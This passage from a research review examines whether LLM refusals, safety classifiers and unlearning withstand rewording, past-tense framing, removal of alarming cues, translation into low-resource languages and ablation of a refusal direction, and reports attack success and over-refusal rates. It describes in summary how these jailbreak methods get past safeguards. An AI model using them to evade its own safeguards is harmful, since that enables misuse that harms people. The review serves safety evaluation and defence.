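| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
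| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

Anthropic says the newest system needs about 1 per cent more computing. The security figures are based on small counts. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the first system and 2 in the exchange classifier. At the first system's rate, they would have found about 4 in the exchange classifier, so chance could explain the difference. The three later systems together had 8 in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the test questions and the testers' rewards also changed over that period. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that had no probe, using considerable effort and automated tools.

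The exchange classifier is an improvement, but it is also a concession that checking the answer alone isn't always enough. An answer's meaning can depend on the request, so the same words can be harmless in one conversation and reveal a secret in another.

### Judging cybersecurity requests by technical content

The security company Irregular proposes reading the request but judging it by what a full answer would contribute. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give an example of two requests for identical actions in a cloud account. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other because of a difference in the opening sentence. To avoid this, the framework ignores the stated purpose and rates five properties:

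- offensive action contribution, the share of an attack that the model would carry out if it complied fully;
- offensive risk, the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm;
- technical complexity, the expertise that the answer would show;
- defensive benefit, how far the answer could improve a system's security;
- expected frequency for legitimate users, how often such requests come up in normal defensive work.

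For example, checking a program for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing code to exploit those flaws contributes much more.

Cybersecurity experts wrote and rated prompts. They then looked for pairs that seemed similar but plausibly called for different decisions, and revised the definitions to distinguish them better. Each organisation can turn the ratings into its own policy. A very strict policy might allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, though Irregular expects this to block many legitimate requests.

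Two requests that differ only in their stated purpose are defined to have the same ratings, which in principle removes one kind of request-keying. A deployed system would need a classifier to assign the ratings, and a request's opening sentence might still affect that classifier. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that the ratings currently depend on manual work by experts and suggests using the ratings as training data.

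*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) argues that content is not enough either, and that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) should base refusals partly on the environment they work in. They would always refuse to help with offensive work on government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems. An agent could therefore refuse to take a technical step in a hospital that it would take in a test network.

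### Disguised answers

An answer check is content-keyed only if its classifier recognises the content in every form. Guard models can learn shortcuts from their training examples, and an answer check that relied on them would depend on the wording of the answer instead of the request. OpenAI explains that an ordinary classifier is not given the policy it enforces and has to infer it from similarities among labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model reads the policy and reasons about it, and a similar model makes the final decision on flagged conversations with Astra. Reasoning about the policy may reduce shortcuts, but small models trained by deliberative alignment also reasoned about a policy and still gave unsafe answers.

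Supporters of answer checks can reply that disguising its answers makes a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. A person without expertise could not tell which answers were wrong. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find disguises that reduce accuracy less, as the researchers acknowledge. The loss might be negligible for a short fact such as Velden's birth city, because the model only has to get one word right.

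Another reply is to combine checks that make different mistakes. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and together they let fewer jailbreaks through than either did alone.

### Harmless answers that add up

A check that evaluates one answer at a time could approve Portugal, the coast and the Douro in turn, since none of them names Porto. Linder and colleagues accept that rating requests one by one has the same weakness and call for additional controls that follow a series of requests. An exchange classifier can take earlier turns into account, but it doesn't have access to the user's other conversations.

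OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes people who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. In response, the company carries safety signals from one conversation to the next and restricts or bans accounts that show a pattern of risky requests. These measures may catch what a check on single answers misses, but they partly rely on inferring users' intent, which checking the answer was supposed to make unnecessary.

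### Downloaded weights

Like other filters, separate classifiers don't protect downloaded weights. Neither does a probe, which reads the model's activations but doesn't change them. Safe-completion training stays with the weights, but it isn't designed to remove knowledge, so further fine-tuning could probably undo it.

Keeping the knowledge in a hosted model can be an advantage because the developer can relax the safeguards for people with a legitimate need. OpenAI offers vetted security teams a form of access to Astra called Daybreak Blue. With this access, Astra completes a test exploit in 92 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.4 per cent under the standard safeguards. Defenders use these exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Unlearning the material would have taken it away from these teams too. But the difference also indicates how much capability the standard safeguards hold back,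 and anyone who obtained the weights could try to recover it.

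## Does refusal hold when a request is reworded or translated?

Researchers have rephrased harmful requests in the past tense, reworded them in neutral terms and translated them into other languages, and each change got many of the requests past refusal-trained models. How much this reveals about what triggers refusal depends on whether the changed request still asks for the same content and whether the reply supplies it.

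### Asking in the past tense

The best-known test of rewording changes only the tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned questions about how people do something into questions about how people did it. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a test set covering ten kinds of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one up to 20 times. The attack on a request counted as successful if any of the replies was unsafe. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based check each judged the replies. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

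| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

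The 88 per cent rate for GPT-4o reflects both the past-tense rewording and 20 attempts. With a single attempt the rate was 57 per cent, so most of the rise came from the rewording.

The effect appears under every judge, but its size varies. For GPT-4o, the success rate was 65 per cent under the Llama-3 judge and 73 per cent under the rule-based check. The Llama-3 figure is more cautious because that judge was instructed to count only replies with specific details. The rule-based check is the least reliable, since it counted 34 per cent of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as successes, while the other judges counted 1 per cent.

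Future-tense questions usually worked less well than past-tense ones, so unfamiliar grammar can't be the whole explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The first explanation would fit better with the wording view, and the second with the harm view. There is some evidence for each. The attack worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where words that signal harm may remain after the rewording. But the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models often identified a past-tense request as possibly harmful, and the models then answered because it was about history.

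Success rates were 84 per cent for o1-mini and 78 per cent for o1-preview when GPT-4 scored the answers, and 50 per cent for both when Llama-3 did. Many of these answers were of limited use to an attacker. For instance, a model might explain in general terms how people write a certain kind of article, without writing one. OpenAI's input filters for these models blocked 78 per cent of the direct requests but only 27 per cent of the past-tense ones.

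### What fixing the past tense shows

If models comply with past-tense requests because they were never trained to refuse them, such training should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed varying amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. The GPT-4 judge again scored attack success, and all figures are percentages.

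| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

When refusals made up 2 per cent of the training examples, attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only 3, so the model was not just refusing more of everything. It also refused harmful requests that were not among its training examples. Once the training covered the past tense, the model could usually recognise harm in that form, which is good evidence that the original refusals were request-keyed.

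The repaired safeguard still appears to be request-keyed. Training taught the model to refuse one more form of request, and the experiment did not test whether the improvement carried over to other kinds of rewording. Reducing attack success to zero also raised over-refusal from 3 to 22 per cent, so part of that last improvement probably came from the model refusing more requests in general. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that rejecting harmful outputs may be easier than covering every input that could produce them, which is the argument for checking outputs.

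Retests on newer models have been small. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) found that past-tense rewording succeeded on 20 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, but it tested only 20 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent. A related retrospective framing succeeded on 52 to 58 per cent of requests to GPT-4o models and on none to two GPT-5 models, whose refusals cited the framing. This suggests that OpenAI's later training covered this form of request, much as the fine-tuning experiment covered the past tense.

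A model's refusal rate on plain requests poorly predicts whether its refusals will hold when requests are reworded. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on politically sensitive requests. When a model refused, an automated search tried up to 64 altered versions of the request. The search got answers to 74.5 per cent of the English requests that Chinese-developed models had first refused. Across all ten models, the initial refusal rate was essentially unrelated to how well refusals held up. These results are preliminary, and the search disguised requests as well as paraphrasing them.

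### Removing the alarming words

The benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench may make refusal look more reliable than it is. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited both for Labelbox, a company that supplies training data. They found that both rely heavily on openly alarming phrases, such as those about stealing or not getting caught, which people with real harmful aims would probably avoid.

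Many of the requests are also near-copies of one another. Golchin and Wetter compared embeddings of the requests and found that over 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 had a near-copy at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent were unique, compared with nearly 94 per cent of an equally large sample of school maths problems. Only 16 per cent of HarmBench's requests had a near-copy at the looser threshold.

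Golchin and Wetter removed near-copies from AdvBench's 520 requests at a threshold of 0.9 and had 207 left. A refusal rate measured on all 520 therefore rests on far fewer than 520 independent tests, and it counts a model's success on one common request many times.

The researchers then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests to remove the alarming cues while keeping the harmful aim and relevant details. An attack counted as successful only if another run of GPT-5.1 judged the reply both unsafe and practical in the real world. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with means over ten models.

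| Test set | Original requests | Rewritten once |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86 | 87.54 |
| HarmBench | 10.55 | 79.10 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54 | 88.06 |

Golchin and Wetter did not use the third test set, StrongREJECT, to develop the method. The effect was large for every model. On AdvBench, the success rate rose from 1.9 to 82.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.4 to 79.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Requiring answers to be practical made little difference, because the judge found nearly all the unsafe replies practical. However, all of these results depend heavily on GPT-5.1, which wrote the new requests and judged the answers.

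### Vocabulary or setting?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse largely because of alarming cues and not because of the harmful aim. Their data show that refusal is request-keyed, provided the judge was right that the answers served the original aim. The claim about cues is less secure because the rewriting changed the vocabulary, moved real people, institutions and situations into invented settings, and implied the harmful purpose instead of stating it. Golchin and Wetter always made these changes together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

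The setting of a request can greatly affect whether a model refuses it. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. US-developed models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

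Moving the request out of a sensitive setting lowered refusal. Inventing the place made little further difference, since the models treated an invented place much like a real foreign one. The requests were harmless, so the result may not carry over to AdvBench, but it shows that changing the setting can have a large effect without removing any alarming vocabulary.

Golchin and Wetter might reply that a sensitive setting is itself a cue, and they do count references to real groups and institutions as possible cues. But a real target can be part of what makes a request harmful. If "cue" covers everything that helps a model recognise harm, evidence that refusals depend on cues no longer counts against the view that models refuse in response to harm.

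The audit also appears to conflict with Kwon's two-by-two test, in which two small models refused harmful requests about as often whether or not the requests contained trigger words. The two results are compatible if refusal depends mainly on how openly a request states its purpose. Kwon's requests stated their purpose bluntly even without trigger words, whereas the audit's rewritten requests only implied it.

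Researchers could settle this by writing each harmful request in eight versions, one for each combination of alarming or neutral vocabulary, real or invented setting, and stated or implied purpose. Human readers would check that all eight ask for the same content and rate how obvious the harm is. The researchers would also need matching harmless requests to see whether a version lowers refusal in general, and they should test both Kwon's small models and the larger ones from the audit.

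If neutral vocabulary alone produced most of the rise in attack success, while readers still found the harm obvious, Golchin and Wetter's conclusion would stand. If success rose mainly when the purpose was implied, the models would seem to refuse when they can recognise the harm and fail when they can't. A probe for harm should then also give lower scores to the versions that got through. The safeguard would be request-keyed in both cases, but the first would call for training on neutrally worded requests, and the second for models that are better at inferring what an answer would be used for.

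### Translation in 2023

Translation is in one respect a cleaner test than rewording, because a good translation replaces every word without changing the request's purpose or setting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that refusal training generalizes across languages but not tenses, because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages. This is roughly right for high-resource languages, which have plenty of text online, but wrong for many others.

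Yong, Menghini and Bach (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023) translated the AdvBench requests into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They sorted the replies by hand into those that engaged with the request, those that refused, and unclear ones that did neither. The table gives the percentages for some of these languages. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out the unclear replies.

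| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear | Engaged, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 47 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 49 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 76 |

Someone who could choose the most effective of the four low-resource languages (the last four in the table) for each request would have succeeded 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 22 per cent for four medium-resource languages and 11 per cent for four high-resource ones.

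In Guarani, GPT-4 engaged with 16 per cent of the requests and refused 18 per cent. In most other cases it failed to give a meaningful answer, sometimes just identifying the language or translating the request into English, so the low engagement rate does not show that the safeguard worked well. The share of access that remains, *g*(*r*)/*u*(*r*), depends on the success rate of an unguarded GPT-4 in each language, which nobody outside OpenAI could measure. If an unguarded model would have given the same unclear replies, the last column is a lower bound on that share. On that assumption, the safeguard blocked at most about half of the available access in Guarani and a seventh in Hmong.

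*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported unsafe output rates of 81 per cent for ChatGPT and 41 per cent for GPT-4. The tests combined translation with malicious instructions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of language.

### Refusal across languages since 2025

Later studies found the same pattern in newer open models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. Qwen2.5's refusal rate fell the most between high- and low-resource languages, from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent, and Gemma 2's fell the least, from 94.5 to 70.3 per cent.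 In low-resource languages, the models refused an average of only 9.8 per cent of harmless requests, so their refusals were not simply random.

How well-resourced a language is doesn't fully explain whether refusal holds in it. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse, on 572 requests in 14 languages. The table gives some of the compliance rates in per cent.

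| Model | English | German | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Llama complied with 13 times as many harmful requests in Japanese as in English, even though Japanese has plenty of text online. Gemma complied much less often, which suggests that how a developer trains a model also matters.

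A refusal rate measured in English doesn't show whether a model refuses the same requests in other languages. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76 per cent of requests that violated Anthropic's policies, but the company ran that shortened set of tests only in English.

### A shared refusal direction

These gaps could arise because models learn a separate refusal mechanism for each language, or because all languages share one that some activate only weakly. Wang and colleagues tested this with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in English. Removing it sharply increased compliance in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, typically raising compliance to around 90 per cent or more. The mechanism therefore seems largely shared, at least among languages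 in which the model already refuses reliably.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests, which are closer together in other languages than in English. Their measure of separation only partly supports this. In Llama, the two kinds of request were better separated in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the model complied with 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4 per cent in German.

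Aziz and colleagues offer a different explanation. They computed a direction *v* for harmfulness from high-resource languages and scored each prompt by *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*, where *h*(*x*) is the model's activations. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

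To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. In English, harmful prompts score around 8 and harmless ones around 1. In Yoruba, harmful prompts score around 4 and harmless ones around −2. Harmful and harmless prompts are almost as easy to tell apart in Yoruba as in English, but few harmful Yoruba prompts exceed the threshold. On this account, the model detects the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

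Two further results support this account. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger amount. A classifier trained on high-resource languages became much more accurate in a new language after the researchers used one or two examples of each class to adjust its threshold. But some prompts got no refusal however much of the direction the researchers added. Like other probes for harm, the direction may also partly track style or topic, which can survive translation.

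The shared direction is less effective in some languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Compliance was 4.9 per cent in English, 24.7 in Belarusian, 87.9 in Bashkir and 92 in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1 per cent in Belarusian, but only to 41 in Bashkir and 43 in Tajik.

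When compliance is already at 92 per cent, removing a refusal direction can't raise it by much. Ivanova therefore measured the fraction of the possible increase that occurred:

Δ = (*c*_after − *c*_before) / (1 − *c*_before),

where *c* is the compliance rate. Removing the direction computed from Tajik prompts had a Δ of zero in Tajik itself, and the Bashkir direction made the model comply less in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with such weak refusal don't reliably control refusal in any language. This is slightly too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25 to 72 per cent, a Δ of about 0.63. It seems more accurate to say that these directions are noisy versions of the shared one.

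### When a model neither refuses nor helps

Compliance in these studies means that the model did not refuse, so a useless reply counts as compliance. In Ivanova's results for Belarusian, compliance was about 24 per cent but the attack success rate was 16 per cent. Counting every harmless reply as a refusal is the opposite mistake, and it makes a model look safe in languages it barely understands.

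Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tried to separate these outcomes. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then decide how to answer. The models fetched the page for 46.9 per cent of the English requests and 67.4 per cent of the same requests in six other languages. The table shows how often, in per cent, they gave a harmful answer after fetching it.

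| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Closed | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

These rates are high partly because the page supplied the harmful material. The smallest models gave fewer harmful answers outside English, but other measurements suggest that this was because they became less capable. Nawal and colleagues asked these models to summarise the aim of each request. The models succeeded for 99 per cent of the English requests but for only 10 to 48 per cent of those in the lower-resource languages. In those languages, the estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8 to 22 per cent, while the share of refusals stayed at about 25 per cent. When requests to reproduce copyrighted text are excluded, harmful answers became less common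 for requests the models had not understood and stayed about as common for those they had understood.

The closed models understood much more and gave harmful answers more often outside English. When Nawal and colleagues compared only requests for which a model had fetched the page in both languages, the rate of harmful answers was still 19 to 39 points higher outside English. Differences in which requests led the models to fetch pages in each language could therefore explain only part of the rise. All four closed models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. An automated judge sorted the replies without human checks, so the exact shares of refusals and failures are uncertain.

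Nawal and colleagues also tested translating only the web page and keeping the request in English, which produced no consistent increase in harm. In a separate test, they gave the closed models an English request and a translated page, and specified the language of the answer. Harmful answers rose from 50.3 per cent when the answer had to be in English to 57.4 per cent when it had to be in the page's language. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. Refusal in these models thus depends on the language of the request and of the answer, even when the page supplies the same content.

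Some replies withhold help without openly refusing. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese-developed models deflected the same political requests 23 per cent of the time in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, for instance by directing the user to official channels. Counting only explicit refusals would have made these models look more permissive in Chinese than they were.

### Training in more languages

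Although models share much of their refusal mechanism across languages, *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that training with safety data from only high-resource languages, such as English, consistently did worse than training that included examples in the other languages. This resembles the past-tense result because in both cases the model needed examples of the form in which it was failing.

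## Does unlearning hold when a question is reworded or translated?

Refusal-trained models often needed training examples in each form of request where they failed. Unlearning is meant to make such examples unnecessary. In tests on factual questions, close paraphrases recover little of the targeted knowledge from many unlearned models, but changing the answer format, script or language often recovers more. How much more depends on the unlearning method and probably on how long it runs.

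### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich judged their Harry Potter model by a "Familiarity" score, in which GPT-4 rated how much the model's writing showed knowledge of the books. Unlearning cut this score by 77 per cent. Lynch, Guo and colleagues gave the model eight further tests, including translation and a change of task, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024).

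The unlearned model still scored lower than the original Llama 2 in Spanish and Russian, which Lynch and colleagues took as a sign that the forgetting carried over to other languages. But Llama 2 handles both languages poorly, so the original model's score also fell sharply and there was less knowledge for unlearning to hide.

Changing the task had a larger effect. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the Familiarity score overstated how well the method worked, because a high score requires the names and terms that the training had replaced with generic ones. So they asked the model trivia questions about the books. It did at least as well as the original model on questions with short answers, and nearly as well on questions with two options. Guessing could account for half of the two-option answers but not for the short ones. The model had apparently learned to avoid the books' vocabulary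 when continuing a story, but it could still answer direct questions about them.

The model also lost familiarity with related subjects it was not meant to forget, such as English mythology, even though it could still answer direct questions about the books.

### Scores below guessing

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* tested two methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's output on other text close to the original model's. The researchers rephrased multiple-choice questions, for example by removing technical terms or translating the questions. They also put five worked examples from an unrelated school or college subject before the question. Translation and worked examples increased accuracy the most.

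The most striking biology result came from a Llama 3 model unlearned with LLMU, which answered 3.0 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly in English and 37.4 per cent in Hindi. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the English result means that the model mostly failed to choose an option.

The study also reports accuracy on only the questions a model answered. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions answered. The table shows the results for WMDP biology in per cent, before and after the most effective change.

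| Model and method | Most effective change | Correct | Answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, LLMU | Hindi | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59 → 49 |
| Llama 3, RMU | Worked examples | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 30 → 30 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | Bengali | 18.5 → 25.4 | 27 → 76 | 69 → 33 |
| Zephyr, RMU | Hindi | 14.6 → 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 39 → 32 |

If the first model had guessed on the 77 per cent of Hindi questions it answered, it would have scored about 19 per cent. Answering more questions could therefore explain nearly half of the rise in its score, but the rest requires some knowledge. The models treated with RMU roughly doubled their overall scores, mostly because they answered more often. Their accuracy on the questions they answered ended only 5 to 7 points above guessing.

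A model can also retain knowledge despite a low total score. Llama 3 with LLMU went from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent on WMDP's cyber-security questions when the researchers translated them into Farsi. This was the study's largest relative gain, though the final score was still lower than guessing would score. The model answered only 38 per cent of the questions, but it got 46.8 per cent of those right, about the same as the original model's 46.6 per cent on all the English questions. It may have answered mainly the easier questions, but it clearly retained some knowledge.

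The study doesn't report the original models' scores on the changed questions. Llama 3 answered 71 per cent of the biology questions correctly in English before unlearning and would probably do worse in Hindi. If its original Hindi score were around 50 per cent, a score of 37.4 per cent after unlearning would mean LLMU had removed only about half of the above-chance accuracy. The researchers also chose the best result from many changes for each model, which tends to exaggerate small gains.

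### Most methods resist rewording

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on eight unlearning methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They scored each model in two ways to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to answer. One score was based on the model's written reply, with 25 per cent credit for any reply that wasn't one of the four letters. The other ignored the reply and used the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

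On the written replies, RMU and a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) both scored around 30 per cent overall. Only 40 per cent of RMU's replies were valid letters, and about 40 per cent of those were correct. About 90 per cent of ELM's replies were valid, but only around 30 per cent were correct. RMU may disrupt some questions less than others, which would make the model more likely to both give a valid letter and answer correctly on those questions.

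The two scores generally agreed closely, so Jang and colleagues conclude that bad formatting wasn't just obscuring correct answers. RMU's results are therefore more reassuring than its many invalid replies might suggest.

Rewording and translation had little effect on unlearning with seven of the eight methods. Four of the seven, including gradient difference, had also reduced the model's general ability, and that damage may partly explain their robustness. The other three, including RMU, kept general ability close to the original, so their results are fairly good evidence that the unlearning doesn't depend on the exact wording, at least for multiple-choice questions.

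ELM was the exception. Its accuracy rose to 57.3 per cent when the researchers put irrelevant Hindi text before the unchanged English question, compared with 66.5 per cent for the original model. That recovers 78 per cent of the original model's advantage over guessing. The other changes had much smaller effects. Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi text works, but suggest that the way the model splits it into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

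Averaged over all the rewordings, ELM looked about as robust as RMU. The average hid the effect of the Hindi text.

### One fact in four formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, studied a larger change in the form in which the model must answer. They had models unlearn facts about 200 well-known people and then measured the probability of correct answers. They tested one set of facts with both plain questions and questions whose answers the model had to spell letter by letter, and another set with both fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice questions.

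The table shows how far each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3, as a percentage of its original value. Rejection tuning and direct preference optimization trained the model on questions and answers, while gradient ascent and NPO trained it on ordinary prose. The last row shows ROCR, a new method.

| Method | Plain question | Same facts, spelled out | Fill in the blank | Same facts, multiple choice |
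|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58 | 19 | 34 | 6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 49 | 12 | 27 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 15 | 49 | 20 |
| NPO | 47 | 17 | 53 | 20 |
| ROCR | 71 | 29 | 60 | 25 |

Every method worked much less well when the answer consisted of different tokens from those used in training. In Mara Velden's case, training might make "Porto" improbable but have little effect on the probability of "B" when Porto is option B. Ye and colleagues call this dependence on the training format "form-dependent bias".

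Guessing again explains part of the difference, because even a model without the knowledge would give the correct letter a probability of about 25 per cent. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the correct letter from 71.5 to 57.2 per cent, which is 31 per cent of the way to guessing. This is higher than the 20 per cent in the table but well below the 49 per cent for the same facts in fill-in-the-blank form. For rejection tuning, the same correction raises the figure only from 6 to 9 per cent, so the effect of rejection tuning almost disappeared in multiple choice.

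The results for a Mistral model show why it is important to check retained facts as well. NPO reduced the probability of spelled-out answers by 80 per cent for people the model was supposed to forget and by 72 per cent for people it was supposed to remember, so most of the apparent generalisation was general damage.

ROCR is meant to avoid this dependence by editing one layer to change how the model represents the person, so that it processes "Stephen King", for example, as "Donald Trump". On Llama 3, this worked better than the other methods in every format, though multiple-choice questions could still recover the information fairly easily. The edit also makes the model state falsehoods, such as that King was the 45th US president. For a private person, this could replace a privacy problem with a complaint about inaccurate data.

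### Measuring what is left

Most of these studies compare a model before and after unlearning, but don't compare it with a model that was never taught the material. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) address this in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* with a benchmark called the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor. It covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which have few online resources, and 25 types of paraphrase, including a control that leaves the question unchanged.

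In the main experiments, the researchers taught three small models facts about TOFU's invented authors, in one of 27 languages at a time, which gave 81 taught models. They also trained a never-taught reference for each. They then used SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU to make the taught models unlearn the forget set in the same language.

For each question, they measured the probability that a model gives the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Let *p*_FT be this probability in the taught model, *p*_U after unlearning, and *p*_O in the never-taught reference. Residual access is

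*R* = (*p*_U − *p*_O) / (*p*_FT − *p*_O).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taught model gives Velden's birth city, Porto, a probability of 0.80 when asked in French, the reference gives it 0.05, and the unlearned model gives it 0.35. Then *R* is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40, so 40 per cent of what the model gained by learning the fact remains. Dividing 0.35 by 0.80 would give 44 per cent, because that counts the reference's guesses as leaked knowledge. If unlearning had pushed the probability down to 0.02, *R* would be −0.04, meaning that the model gives Porto a lower probability than a model never trained on Velden does.

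Skow and colleagues also compared methods after similar amounts of forgetting. During training, they repeatedly measured how much of the gap between *p*_FT and *p*_O had closed in the language of unlearning, and kept the first version of the model in which at least 95 per cent of it had closed. When they unlearned in several languages, the average had to reach 95 per cent and every language at least 90 per cent. Otherwise, a method could appear to generalise better just because it ran for longer and damaged the model more.

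### Forgetting across 174 languages and scripts

The table shows average removal, 1 − *R*, as a percentage. The last column gives the average residual access in each model's worst language.

| Method | Language of unlearning | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Access left in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 26.2 |
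| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

When tested in the language used for unlearning, RMU models were on average indistinguishable from models that had never learned the facts. When both the question and the answer were in another language, average removal fell to 63.5 per cent, and removal reached 90 per cent in only 18 per cent of languages. Evaluators who tested only in the language used for unlearning would therefore have judged the safeguard complete, even though three-quarters of the access remained in some other language.

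Gradient difference's result of 110.5 per cent means that the correct answer became less probable on average than in the reference. This suggests excessive suppression, so the result isn't better than 100 per cent. But about a quarter of the access remained in the worst language, so the average doesn't show both the excessive and the insufficient forgetting.

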